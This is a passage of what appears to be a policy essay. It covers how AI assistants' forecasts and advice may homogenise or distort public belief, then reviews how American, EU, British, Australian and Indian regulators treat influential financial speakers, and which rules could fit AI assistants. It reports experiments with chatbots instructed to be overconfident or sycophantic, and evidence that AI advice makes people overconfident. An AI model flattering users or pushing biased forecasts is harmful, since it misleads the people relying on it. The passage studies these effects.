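*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence, from a trial that randomly assigned 991 people to one of three chatbots. In November 2023 they forecast six quantities for the end of that year, such as the dollar's value in roubles and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. The researchers instructed one chatbot, based on GPT-4 Turbo, to reason like a superforecaster. They instructed a second, based on the same model, to be overconfident and to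 neglect how often similar events had happened before. The control group used a weaker model that would not make forecasts.

Both GPT-4 chatbots helped individuals. Average errors were 24% smaller with the careful one and 28% smaller with the overconfident one. The results for the crowd depend on a question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, which many participants seem to have confused with Bitcoin's price. The overconfident chatbot happened to lead people to much larger numbers, which were closer to the truth. The table gives the errors in standardised units, with and without that question:

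| | Control | Careful chatbot | Overconfident chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Crowd median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Individuals, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Crowd median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

With the Bitcoin question excluded, people who used the overconfident chatbot were individually more accurate than the control group, but the median of their forecasts was nearly twice as far off as the control group's. People who worry about shared errors expect this pattern. When the researchers asked the overconfident chatbot for its own forecasts, all six were too high, by between 13% and 471%, and taking the median of many people's forecasts doesn't remove a bias they share.

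The careful chatbot did not harm the crowd's forecasts in either comparison, so the quality of the advice seems to matter more than whether people share it. Schoenegger and colleagues had not planned the comparison without the Bitcoin question, and they draw no firm conclusion about crowds. Their description also doesn't make it entirely clear whether the crowd figures are errors of the median forecast or medians of individual errors, and only the first would measure the crowd's accuracy. The trial does not show how well people would have forecast without any AI.

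In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) report a larger experiment on whether AI advice makes decisions more alike. They recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each of them ten of 30 tasks. Two of the 30 were forecasts, one of a company's earnings and one of the value of $100 invested in the S&P 500 after three years. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either made their decision right away or discussed it with a chatbot before deciding.

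The chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with people and flatter them. It raised 63% more arguments for a participant's initial view than against it. Even so, the conversations brought people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive participants further apart. Telling the chatbot to be more sycophantic weakened the convergence but did not reverse it. People who used AI at least once a week converged more than others.

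These findings weaken the argument that chatbots keep opinions diverse by telling everyone what they want to hear. But people also converge when they learn the right answer. The chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks that had a right answer, so at least part of the convergence was useful. The average also covers many tasks that have little to do with forecasting, such as deciding how much money to give to a stranger.

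People sometimes accept an assistant's wrong answers. In the experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice were about 18 percentage points less accurate than people without it, much more confident, and less willing to withhold judgment. Paying them for accuracy did not detectably reduce the harm. Their reluctance to withhold judgment is a separate problem for public forecasts, because people who don't know can otherwise stay out or give a cautious answer.

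Consulting several assistants offers less protection than it seems to. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants received advice from panels of up to five AI models and tended to follow it when the whole panel agreed. This worked well because unanimous panels were usually right, but agreement is weaker evidence when the models share errors. If two assistants each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, the answers they agree on will be wrong about 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but about 5% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.39.

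Crowds can lose their independence without any AI. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues had 144 people answer each factual question five times. Those who saw other participants' answers between rounds gave increasingly similar estimates and grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. The truth also tended to end up near the edge of the range of estimates. Suppose the right answer is 100 and three people first guess 60, 80 and 130. If they then settle on 80, 85 and 92, an outsider would see close agreement and might not consider 100.

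In other experiments, cited in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), small groups discussed a question and agreed on an answer. The average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of a large crowd whose members answered independently. This may be because people in a discussion can hear one another's reasons and reject bad ones, whereas people who see only one another's estimates can do little except move towards them. If so, users who ask an assistant for its evidence should spread fewer errors than users who ask only for a probability, provided they can judge the evidence.

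### Forecasts that change what they predict

The forecasts discussed so far could not affect the events they predicted, but a forecast that enough people hear can change the outcome. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made reliable economic forecasting impossible, because any authoritative forecast would alter the behaviour it predicted.

Two papers answered this argument in 1954, one by Herbert Simon on elections and one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices. They showed that a published forecast can still come true if the forecaster allows for the public's reaction. Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but loses a quarter of a point for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%, because some supporters stay at home. Then

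actual share = 55 − 0.25 × (forecast − 50)

A forecast of 55% would be wrong, because the candidate would get 53.75%. A forecast of 54% would lower the candidate's share by exactly one point and would be correct.

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that there is always a forecast that stays correct after the public reacts to it, if the outcome lies within fixed limits and the reaction has no sudden jumps. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a graph. A vote share can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, it must equal the result at some point. If the reaction does jump, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if many drivers avoid a road once a traffic service predicts that it will be more than half full, the road might be 80% full after any forecast of 50% or less and 20% full after any higher one, so no published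 forecast would be right.

The theorem does not specify how strongly people will react to a forecast, and for an assistant the reaction depends on how many people use it. Suppose the chance of a recession is 20% if nobody hears a forecast, but if everybody hears one, the chance rises by half a percentage point for each point forecast, because worried people spend less. The correct forecast is then 40%. If the assistant reaches only 30% of people and the effect shrinks in proportion, the correct forecast is about 23.5%. As the assistant gained users, its operator would have to keep changing the forecast, even if nothing else in the economy changed.

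There can also be more than one correct forecast. If a bank's customers hear that 10% of depositors will withdraw their money, perhaps 10% will, but if they hear that 90% will, most may rush to withdraw. Either forecast could come true, so whoever publishes one helps decide what happens to the bank. An operator with enough performative power could therefore do great harm without its assistant making an inaccurate forecast.

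Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which do not affect events, from public ones. An assistant's answer fits neither category well, because each user receives it alone but millions may act on it. Its operator might treat every conversation as private and so fail to account for the answers' combined effect.

Elections provide evidence of such effects. Until a reform in 2005, voters in some French overseas territories voted after the media had published exit polls from mainland France. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit polls, turnout, and bandwagon voting*, estimate that knowing the likely result reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. Those who did vote were more likely to choose the expected winner. A forecast made weeks before an election should have a smaller effect, because it leaves much more doubt about the result than an exit poll taken when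 most of the country has voted.

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found that forecasts of each candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the outcome and less likely to vote in experiments, including a game in which voting cost money. Many people also confused the chance of winning with the share of the vote. A candidate with 52% support in the polls may have an 80% chance of winning, which someone who makes this mistake would read as a landslide. An assistant that answers "who will win?" with a probability could cause the same confusion, but unlike a newspaper, it could also explain the difference to each user.

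### AI traders on prediction markets

Prices on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi are also public forecasts, and AI systems can trade there. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. On Polymarket, where they started later and could choose among far more questions, they lost 1.1% on average. Doing more research did not improve their results.

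Better systems may have done well since. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) gives second-hand reports of company founders claiming large AI trading profits on both markets. There seems to be no reliable public figure for AI's share of the trading. Zhang and colleagues kept their models' bets too small to move prices, so their experiment cannot show whether AI traders make the markets more accurate.

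AI can match these markets with little information. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had three small models from different companies discuss 44 questions about the 2026 football World Cup. The models had no internet access, and their training data ended before the draw. Their agreed forecasts were about as accurate as Polymarket's prices, though 44 questions are too few to rule out a modest difference. Google's Gemini, one of the three, did better alone than the group.

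A market whose traders all rely on one model would lose most of the benefit of having many traders. In the market simulated in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten traders using the same model had errors with a correlation of about 0.68, which made them about as informative as 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single trader, who was right 70.2% of the time. A real market would also include people and traders using other models, who could profit by betting against a shared mistake.

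Some AI forecasts depend on market prices. Good Judgment reports that when GPT-4.5 could see prediction-market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. An assistant that copies a good market gives its users a good forecast. But if traders then consult the assistant, they get the market price back as though it were a second opinion, and trading on it adds no new information.

Copying also gives outsiders an easy way to influence an assistant. In the Manifold experiment, random bets had lasting effects on prices. An assistant that relied on such a market would pass the distorted price on to users who had never heard of the site, and the bettor would not need access to the operator's systems.

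## How regulators have treated influential voices

Long before chatbots existed, regulators were dealing with people whose statements could move prices. Some of their rules require speakers to tell the truth. Others require them to disclose who paid them or what they own, to hold a licence, or to release information to everyone at the same time.

### Telling the truth

In September 2018 the SEC sued Musk over his "funding secured" tweet about possibly taking Tesla private at $420 a share. According to the SEC's complaint, Musk had met Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund but had not discussed a price or other key terms with any potential funder. He had added about 20% to the share price, which gave $419, and rounded up to $420 partly because of the number's link with marijuana.

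The two sides settled within days. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and Musk stepped down as chair of Tesla's board for three years. He also had to get Tesla's approval before publishing anything that could reasonably contain important information about the company.

That wording left Musk to judge which posts were important enough to submit. In February 2019 he tweeted that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year, then corrected this hours later because the company expected to deliver only about 400,000. The SEC asked the court to hold him in contempt, saying he had not sought approval for a single tweet about Tesla since the policy took effect. The judge told both sides to negotiate, and in April they replaced the general wording with a list of topics that always needed a securities lawyer's approval, including production figures,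 finances, mergers and Musk's own dealings in Tesla shares.

Disputes continued even with the list. In May 2020 Musk tweeted that Tesla's share price was too high. According to letters that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, the SEC thought this post had needed approval, while Tesla's lawyers called it a personal opinion. The SEC did not go back to court. In November 2021 Musk asked Twitter users whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla shares, and the SEC demanded documents about whether a lawyer had approved the poll. Musk then asked the court to end the arrangement, arguing that it violated his right to free speech. A trial judge refused in 2022, an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The courts refused mainly because Musk had agreed to the terms and could not withdraw once they became inconvenient.

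The settlement does not seem to have changed Musk's habits much. In December 2018 Musk told *60 Minutes* that nobody had censored any tweets since the settlement, and said, "I do not respect the SEC." The fine was about a thousandth of Musk's wealth at the time. Nobody outside Tesla can count the tweets that a lawyer stopped or that Musk decided not to write, so it is hard to know what Musk would have posted without the settlement.

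Investors can also sue, and two San Francisco juries reached different results about Musk. In the first case, over his "funding secured" statement, the judge ruled before the trial that the statement was false and reckless, so the jury mainly had to decide whether it had mattered to investors and cost them money. The jury cleared Musk in 2023 after two hours, according to *Musk Jury to Decide if Twitter Deal ‘On Hold’ Post Was Fraud* (Poritz, 2026).

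The second case, *Pampena v. Musk*, concerned Musk's $44 billion purchase of Twitter. On 13 May 2022, less than three weeks after Twitter's board accepted the offer, Musk tweeted that the deal was "temporarily on hold" until Twitter supported its claim that fewer than 5% of its accounts were fake. Four days later he tweeted that the deal "cannot move forward" without proof. Shareholders who sold in the following months said that Musk was trying to push the share price down to renegotiate the deal or get out of it. On 20 March 2026 the jury found that both tweets had misled investors, but rejected claims about other statements and an overall scheme to defraud.

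The D&O Diary's *Jury in Rare Securities Suit Trial Finds Musk Misled Twitter Investors* (2026) reports that jurors set damages of between $3 and $8 per share for each of 98 trading days, so someone who sold 1,000 shares on a $5 day would be owed $5,000. The investors' lawyers put the total at roughly $2.5 billion, more than a hundred times Musk's 2018 fine. Such verdicts are rare. Investors have filed more than 7,000 securities class actions in the United States since 1995, and fewer than 30 have gone to trial.

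In July Judge Charles Breyer upheld the verdict on the first tweet and overturned it on the second. The second tweet had not cost investors money because the market had not reacted to it, according to Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026). Private suits over false statements therefore depend on much the same evidence as an event study. Someone who misled investors without causing a visible price reaction would be hard to sue, even if the price drifted a long way over several months.

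Musk appealed. *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (The News International, 2026) reports that he argued in a filing of 23 November that nothing connected the 9.7% fall in Twitter's shares on 13 May to any falsehood in the tweet. This argument has some force, because the tweet also revealed that Musk had doubts about the purchase. If the doubts were genuine, some of the fall may have been a reasonable response to true news. Musk also argues that the sellers did not rely on the tweet, so the judge should not have let them sue as a group. American courts usually presume that people who trade in a busy market rely on its price, and so indirectly on any public statement that affected it. Without that presumption, each of thousands of sellers would have to show that they read the tweet and acted on it.

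### Revealing who paid

Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 bans touting. It is illegal to publicise a security, even truthfully, in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer without fully disclosing the payment and its amount.

In June 2021 the television personality Kim Kardashian posted about a crypto token, EMAX, to about 225 million Instagram followers. Kardashian labelled the post "#AD" but did not disclose the $250,000 that the company behind the token had paid for it. In October 2022 Kardashian settled with the SEC for $1.26 million, without admitting or denying its findings, and agreed not to promote crypto securities for three years. Charles Randell, then chair of the FCA, had suggested that the post might be the financial promotion with "the single biggest audience reach in history". The disclosure rule did not depend on audience size and would also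 have applied to a paid post to 200 people.

The rule is easy to apply because the SEC needs to establish only a few facts, most of which appear in bank records and contracts. But it covers only payments from issuers, underwriters and dealers, so it usually doesn't apply when a hedge fund pays for praise of a share it owns. It also covers only securities. In February 2025 the SEC's staff said that typical meme coins, crypto tokens that people buy mainly because of a joke or trend, are not securities. Someone who promotes one for money may still have to disclose the payment under consumer-protection rules on endorsements, but those rules don't generally require disclosing the amount.

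### Revealing what the speaker owns

Scalping means buying a security, recommending it to others, then selling when the price rises. The leading American case is *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), which involved a firm whose newsletter had roughly 5,000 subscribers. Six times in eight months of 1960, the firm bought shares shortly before recommending them as long-term investments. Each time, the price and trading volume rose within a few days, and the firm sold at a profit.

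The Supreme Court ruled that the SEC could force the firm to disclose this practice without proving that the firm had meant to harm its clients or that they had lost money. The justices reasoned that an adviser who trades this way may be tempted, perhaps unconsciously, to recommend stocks that will jump when readers buy them rather than good investments. Clients need to know about this temptation to judge the advice properly. The firm could keep trading this way as long as it told them.

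That duty comes from the Investment Advisers Act, which covers people who are paid for advice. Many influencers post for free and make their money by trading, so prosecutors have relied on general fraud law. In December 2022 they charged eight people linked to Atlas Trading, an online forum with more than 250,000 members. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Fraud Enforcement at Stake in Influencers' Pump-and-Dump Appeal*, the defendants had nearly 2 million followers between them and allegedly made more than $114 million. Prosecutors said the defendants encouraged followers to buy shares and implied that they were holding their own, while selling or planning to sell.

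A trial judge dismissed the charges in March 2024. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the judge thought that the followers had lost only accurate information about the defendants' plans, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2023 that depriving someone of useful economic information is not enough for fraud. But in a separate case in 2025, the Supreme Court held that fraud is complete once someone obtains money through an important lie, whether or not they intend to cause a loss. In October 2025, an appeals court relied on that ruling to reinstate the Atlas charges, in an opinion by Judge Engelhardt (2025). The decision allows the case to go to trial but does not settle whether the defendants did what prosecutors allege.

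Andrew Left published investment research as Citron Research and often appeared on business television. On 1 June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted him on 13 of 17 counts of securities fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Andrew Left Conviction Is a Social Media Securities Fraud Signal* (2026) calls this the government's first criminal trial conviction under its theory that online market commentary becomes fraud when the speaker trades deceptively.

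Left often sold shares short, betting that their price would fall, and then published criticism of the company. At other times he bet on a rise and published praise. According to the Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*, before publishing he placed orders to close these bets, and the scheme made more than $21 million. He often used cheap options that expired within five days of the commentary. Suppose a share costs $50, and for $1 a trader buys an option to purchase it at $50 before Friday. If a post lifts the price to $53, the option is worth at least $3. The trader has tripled the money, while someone who bought the share has gained 6%. Most people who buy such options lose money if the price doesn't move by Friday, but Left could choose when to publish commentary that would move it.

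Prosecutors said that Andrew Left had given a false impression of his independence and of how long he would keep his bets. Their case did not depend on his reports being untrue, according to Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*. Left had warned readers that Citron might trade at any time, but prosecutors said he should have written "will" instead of "may" because he already planned to trade.

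Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* sets out the main objection. The judge told jurors to consider whether Left should have disclosed his plan to close a bet, apparently relying on a Supreme Court ruling about opinions in companies' share-offering documents. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, argues that the ruling should not apply to Left because he was not selling shares to the public and owed Twitter users no special duty of care. A short seller can also sincerely believe that a share is worth far less than its price and still take a quick profit when it falls. But in that case Left could have told readers about the plan with almost no downside, except perhaps that fewer of them would have followed him.

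The court set Left's sentencing for 31 August, and Left intended to appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026) reports that the defence had asked for a mistrial because the jurors filled in an outdated form and found Left guilty of a charge that was not part of the trial.

Regulators can also bring civil cases over scalping. Law360's *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial* reports that a New York judge upheld the SEC's win against a penny stock trader over a $2.5 million scheme.

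European Union law deals with these practices more directly, so prosecutors do not have to rely on a general fraud law. Under Article 12 of the 2014 Market Abuse Regulation, market manipulation includes taking a position in an asset, voicing an opinion about it in the media, including newspapers and social media, and profiting from the effect on its price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest at the same time. The article also prohibits spreading false or misleading signals about an asset if the speaker "ought to have known" that the information was false, so it applies to some careless speakers as well as liars.

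Article 20 applies to honest speakers too. Anyone who publicly recommends an investment must take reasonable care to present the information objectively and must disclose their interests. Rules from 2016 also require them to identify themselves and separate facts from opinions. Professionals, and anyone who repeatedly recommends investments while presenting themselves as an expert, must also say whether they would gain from a rise or a fall in a company's share price if their position exceeds 0.5% of its share capital. For a company worth €10 billion, that is €50 million, a sum few influencers could invest. A speaker with a smaller position must judge whether it is likely to impair their objectivity, in which case they must still disclose it.

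### Holding a licence

Financial regulators also decide who may give advice. The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need a regulator's authorisation from those that do not, and countries draw it in very different places.

In the United States, someone who publishes the same advice for everyone usually doesn't need a licence. The SEC revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an investment adviser in 1981, after he was convicted of offences that included taking a client's money. He kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC sued. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled for Lowe because the Investment Advisers Act exempts genuine newspapers and financial publications of "general and regular circulation".

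Under the ruling, a publication must meet three conditions to qualify for the exemption. Its advice must be impersonal, meaning not tailored to individual clients. It must contain honest commentary, not touting. And it must appear regularly, not whenever the publisher wants to cause a burst of buying. Nobody had accused Lowe of scalping through the newsletters. A publisher that meets these conditions is exempt whether it has 1,000 subscribers or 10 million. Publishers with larger audiences are less likely to be able to give each reader personal advice, so the most influential financial writers often need no licence.

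Australia takes almost the opposite approach. Its Corporations Act defines financial product advice to include any recommendation or opinion intended to influence someone's decision about a financial product. Anyone who makes a business of giving such advice needs a licence, even if the advice is general. News media are exempt unless their main purpose is to give advice, so a newsletter of share tips that is legal in New York could be a crime in Australia. In December 2022 the Federal Court ruled that Tyson Scholz, an Instagram influencer known as the "ASX Wolf", had broken this law by selling share-trading courses and tips without a licence. The court later permanently banned him from running such a business.

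British law regulates promotion as well as advice. Under section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, nobody acting in the course of business may invite or induce people to invest unless an authorised firm gives or approves the message. Breaking this rule can lead to two years in prison. In May 2024 the FCA charged nine people over an unauthorised foreign-exchange trading scheme. It accuses seven of them, reality television personalities with a combined 4.5 million Instagram followers, of promoting the account that gave the trading advice. The rule does not normally cover someone who praises a share purely as a hobby, however large their audience.

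India's securities regulator, SEBI, requires people who give investment advice or recommend securities as a business to register. In October 2023 it ordered Mohammad Nasiruddin Ansari, who posted as "Baap of Chart", to hand over about 172 million rupees that customers had paid for what Ansari called educational courses. SEBI found that Ansari had advertised large profits from trading but had lost about 29 million rupees in two and a half years.

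Many unregistered influencers describe themselves as teachers, so SEBI has tried to define teaching. A January 2025 circular barred anyone who claims only to educate from using market prices less than three months old to discuss a particular security. Teachers can still explain past events, but they can't easily disguise a tip as a lesson. SEBI has also forbidden the brokers and funds it supervises from working with unregistered people who give advice or promise returns. This removes much of the money influencers earn by sending customers to brokers, without SEBI having to find and prosecute each influencer.

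### Telling everyone at once

The SEC adopted Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") in 2000 to keep listed companies from giving important news to some investors before others. If a company intentionally gives important unpublished information to investors or analysts who are likely to trade on it, it must publish the information at the same time. If it discloses the information by accident, it must publish promptly.

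In July 2012 Netflix's chief executive, Reed Hastings, wrote on Facebook that customers had watched more than a billion hours in June. The statement was true, and about 200,000 people followed the account, but Netflix had never told investors to look for company news there. The SEC investigated but brought no case. In an April 2013 report, it explained that companies may announce news on social media if they have first told investors which accounts to watch. An executive's personal account would probably not qualify without such notice, even with a very large following.

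Tesla gave notice in November 2013 that Musk's Twitter account was a possible source of company news. In 2018, the SEC relied on that notice to treat his "funding secured" tweet as official information about Tesla. The rule behind the notice was meant to give everyone equal access to company news, but it also helped turn a personal account into an official source that could move Tesla's share price.

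The regulation applies only to companies and people who speak for them, so it does not stop a newsletter from sending its tips to its best-paying subscribers first.

### Whether the rules changed behaviour

Regulation FD has some of the best evidence of success. Gintschel and Markov (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD*, found that share prices moved 28% less in response to analysts' reports and forecasts after the rule took effect, as one would expect if companies had stopped giving analysts private information. The technology bubble was collapsing during the same period, so the rule may not explain the whole drop.

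Fines for touting don't seem to have deterred celebrities enough. The SEC warned them about undisclosed crypto promotions in 2017, and in 2018 it settled with the boxer Floyd Mayweather and the music producer DJ Khaled for making them. Both cases were widely covered, yet Kardashian and others whom the SEC later fined posted about EMAX less than three years later. But these are only the people the SEC caught, and the earlier cases may have led others to turn down offers.

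Many influencers seem to ignore even their simplest duty, which is to label advertising. A European Commission review of 576 influencers on various subjects, published in 2024, found that 97% had posted commercial content but only one in five consistently labelled it as advertising. An influencer is likely to weigh the fee for a post against the small chance of a fine. If a post earns $50,000 and carries a 2% chance of a $250,000 penalty, the expected penalty is only $5,000.

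Unlicensed advice is also difficult to stop because influencers can post from anywhere. In June 2025 the FCA and regulators from five other countries and territories acted together against illegal promotions. The FCA reported three arrests in Britain and 50 public warnings, which it expected to lead to more than 650 requests for platforms to remove content. These figures count what the regulators did, but a useful measure of success would be how many people still saw illegal promotions a few months later, or how much money they lost.

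Left's case changed behaviour more visibly, even before the verdict. Muddy Waters used to tell readers it intended to start closing "a substantial majority" of its short positions on publication. After Left's indictment in 2024, it added "possibly all". Another firm, Kerrisdale Capital, told readers to assume it had sold many of the shares just before publishing and would buy many back immediately afterwards.

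These warnings probably help readers, at least while only some firms give them. But if every firm tells readers to assume the worst, whatever it plans, readers can no longer use the warning to tell a firm that is about to sell from one that will wait a year. The phrase "may trade" had the same weakness. A firm could solve this by publishing the size of its position and the price at which it has arranged to close it, although other traders could then use that information against it.

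### Whether disclosure helps the listener

Most of these rules assume that people who know about a conflict of interest will discount the advice by roughly the right amount. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each received a suggestion from an adviser who had a better view.

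Some advisers earned more when participants' estimates were accurate, and they suggested about $16.50 on average. Others earned more when the estimates were high, and they suggested about $20. A third group also earned more from high estimates, but participants were told about this incentive. These advisers suggested about $24.

Participants discounted the advice after hearing about the conflict of interest, but by less than the advisers had inflated it in response to the disclosure. For example, if disclosure leads an adviser to say $24 instead of $20, and the listener takes off $2 because of the warning, the listener is left with $22, which is still more than $20. When the conflict was disclosed, advisers earned more on average and participants earned less.

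Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discounting they expect from listeners, or they may feel that giving a warning permits them to be biased. Both reasons could apply to an influencer, who may feel free to praise a share extravagantly after writing "I own this, so I'm biased". However, participants in the experiment could not punish a dishonest adviser or find a better one.

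In later experiments, disclosure worked better under some conditions. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict but became more likely to follow the advice, partly because refusing would seem like an accusation. This pressure weakened when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private. An influencer's followers usually do decide in private, so they should feel less of this pressure than a customer meeting a broker in person.

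*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) examines advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest, unlike those in Cain and colleagues' study. Requiring disclosure led more of them to turn it down, and their advice became less biased. So disclosure may do more good by changing what advisers accept than by changing how listeners react. This suggests that regulators should pay most attention to conflicts that a speaker can avoid, such as a fee for a single post.

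Investors differ in how well they account for advisers' interests. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) studied trading after recommendations from stock analysts, whose employers often earn fees from the companies they assess. Large investors discounted the recommendations, and did so more heavily when the analyst's employer had such a connection. Small investors mostly took "buy" recommendations literally, regardless of any connection. They could have found out about the connections, but it's unclear how many did.

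### What brings a speaker under the rules

A speaker's reach is a poor guide to the quality of their advice. In *Finfluencers* (2023), Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues studied 29,000 people who posted about shares on the social network StockTwits. They estimated that 56% had negative skill, meaning that people would do worse by following their advice than by ignoring it. This group also had more followers than the skilled minority.

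Even so, the rules for influential voices depend mainly on what speakers do, whom they work for, or what they stand to gain. Imagine someone with 200 million followers who sincerely recommends a share, is wrong about it, and has neither accepted money nor taken a position:

| Rule | What makes it apply | Would it restrict this person? |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 10b-5 | A deceptive statement, made knowingly or recklessly | No |
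| US Section 17(b) | Undisclosed pay from an issuer, underwriter or dealer | No |
| US Investment Advisers Act | Being in the business of giving paid advice | No |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, Article 20 | Publicly recommending an investment | Yes, but it would require only reasonable care and disclosure |
| UK Section 21 | Inviting or inducing people to invest in the course of business | Only if the post is part of a business |
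| Australian licensing | Carrying on a business that includes financial advice | Only if the person runs such a business |
| Regulation FD | Selective disclosure of important news by a listed company | No |

The European rule comes closest to covering this person, but its basic duties would be the same for someone with 200 followers. Reach can still affect a case in practice. A regulator with limited staff is more likely to investigate a famous person, and a large audience makes it easier to prove that a false statement moved the price.

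Regulators have reasons not to base a duty on reach alone. Someone can gain a million followers overnight without doing anything that suggests dishonesty, and follower counts are easy to inflate. In the United States, such a duty would also face a constitutional challenge. Three justices in *Lowe* would have decided the case on free-speech grounds, because they thought the government could not stop Lowe from publishing impersonal advice just by refusing him a licence.

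Spain has come closer than most countries to regulating influential voices by audience size. In 2022 its securities regulator began requiring ten days' notice of crypto advertising campaigns aimed at 100,000 people or more, including those that paid influencers to take part. A 2024 decree extended some broadcasting rules to influencers with at least a million followers on one platform, or two million across several. The decree covers only those who also publish at least 24 videos a year and earn at least €300,000 a year from their online activity, so an equally popular influencer who earns nothing from posting is exempt.

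## Which disclosure and conduct rules could fit an AI assistant

A person in Britain who asks ChatGPT which fund to buy gets an answer that no financial regulator supervises. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit, though a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it. In the FCA's July 2026 survey of adults aged 18 to 40, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that regulation covered financial information from AI. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) gives the figure as 40%. In a larger survey in April, only 40% of consumers knew that they would have no formal route to redress after taking investment advice from a general-purpose assistant.

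### Britain

Whether British financial regulation applies to a company depends on what the company does, whatever kind of company it is. In July Mills recommended that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) take three to six months to review how people use general-purpose assistants for investments, pensions, mortgages and debts. The review would cover how the legal definition of advice applies to a conversation, and whether a company with an all-purpose product gives advice "by way of business". The FCA would then change its guidance, ask the government to change which activities are regulated, or leave the rules as they are. Mills worries that paid placement and referral fees could become established in chatbots before regulators react.

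Mills also points to the Designated Activities Regime as a middle course. It lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under FCA rules without requiring the company to obtain full authorisation. The FCA could then set rules for answering investment questions without treating OpenAI as a financial adviser.

The FCA has moved cautiously since. In her 19 October speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026), Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" about the limits of their financial information, but set no deadline. By then the FCA was working six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing plans. On 22 October its head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, ruled out campaigning for new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm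 on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

In November the FCA published its expectations for AI agents. A company may need authorisation once its agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, even if it calls itself a technology provider (Stan, 2026, *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*). Financial advice and promotions may also need authorisation, and the FCA now wants firms to support their disclaimers with operational safeguards (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). At the end of the month the FCA was still emphasising AI agents, and gave firms examples of good and poor practice (O’Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

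This focus on agents leaves out most of the influence an assistant has on collective belief. Someone who reads an assistant's recommendation and buys the share through an ordinary broker has not used an agent. Mills expects the regulatory perimeter to come under pressure earlier, when AI makes personalised recommendations but the human still decides.

The solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's reading of current law in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), arguing that its view of general-purpose AI "deserves serious scrutiny". His argument has some merit, because British law is in one respect stricter on companies without authorisation. They may need it to advise on the merits of a particular share even if the advice is general, whereas most authorised firms give regulated advice only when they make a personal recommendation. But the law also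 exempts publications and news services whose main purpose is not investment advice, and an AI assistant's operator could claim to be in a similar position.

### The United States

An American operator might rely on the publisher exemption that protected Christopher Lowe's newsletters, but the Supreme Court's conditions fit some of an assistant's answers better than others. A general answer about whether Nvidia looks expensive is impersonal, much like a newsletter, while an answer to a user who uploads a pension statement and asks what to sell is personal. The same product could therefore count as a publisher in some conversations and an investment adviser in others.

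Without the exemption, an operator that met the legal definition of an investment adviser would owe its clients a duty of loyalty and have to disclose conflicts of interest. The definition covers people in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. A monthly subscription might count as compensation, but the operator could reply that users are paying for a general tool.

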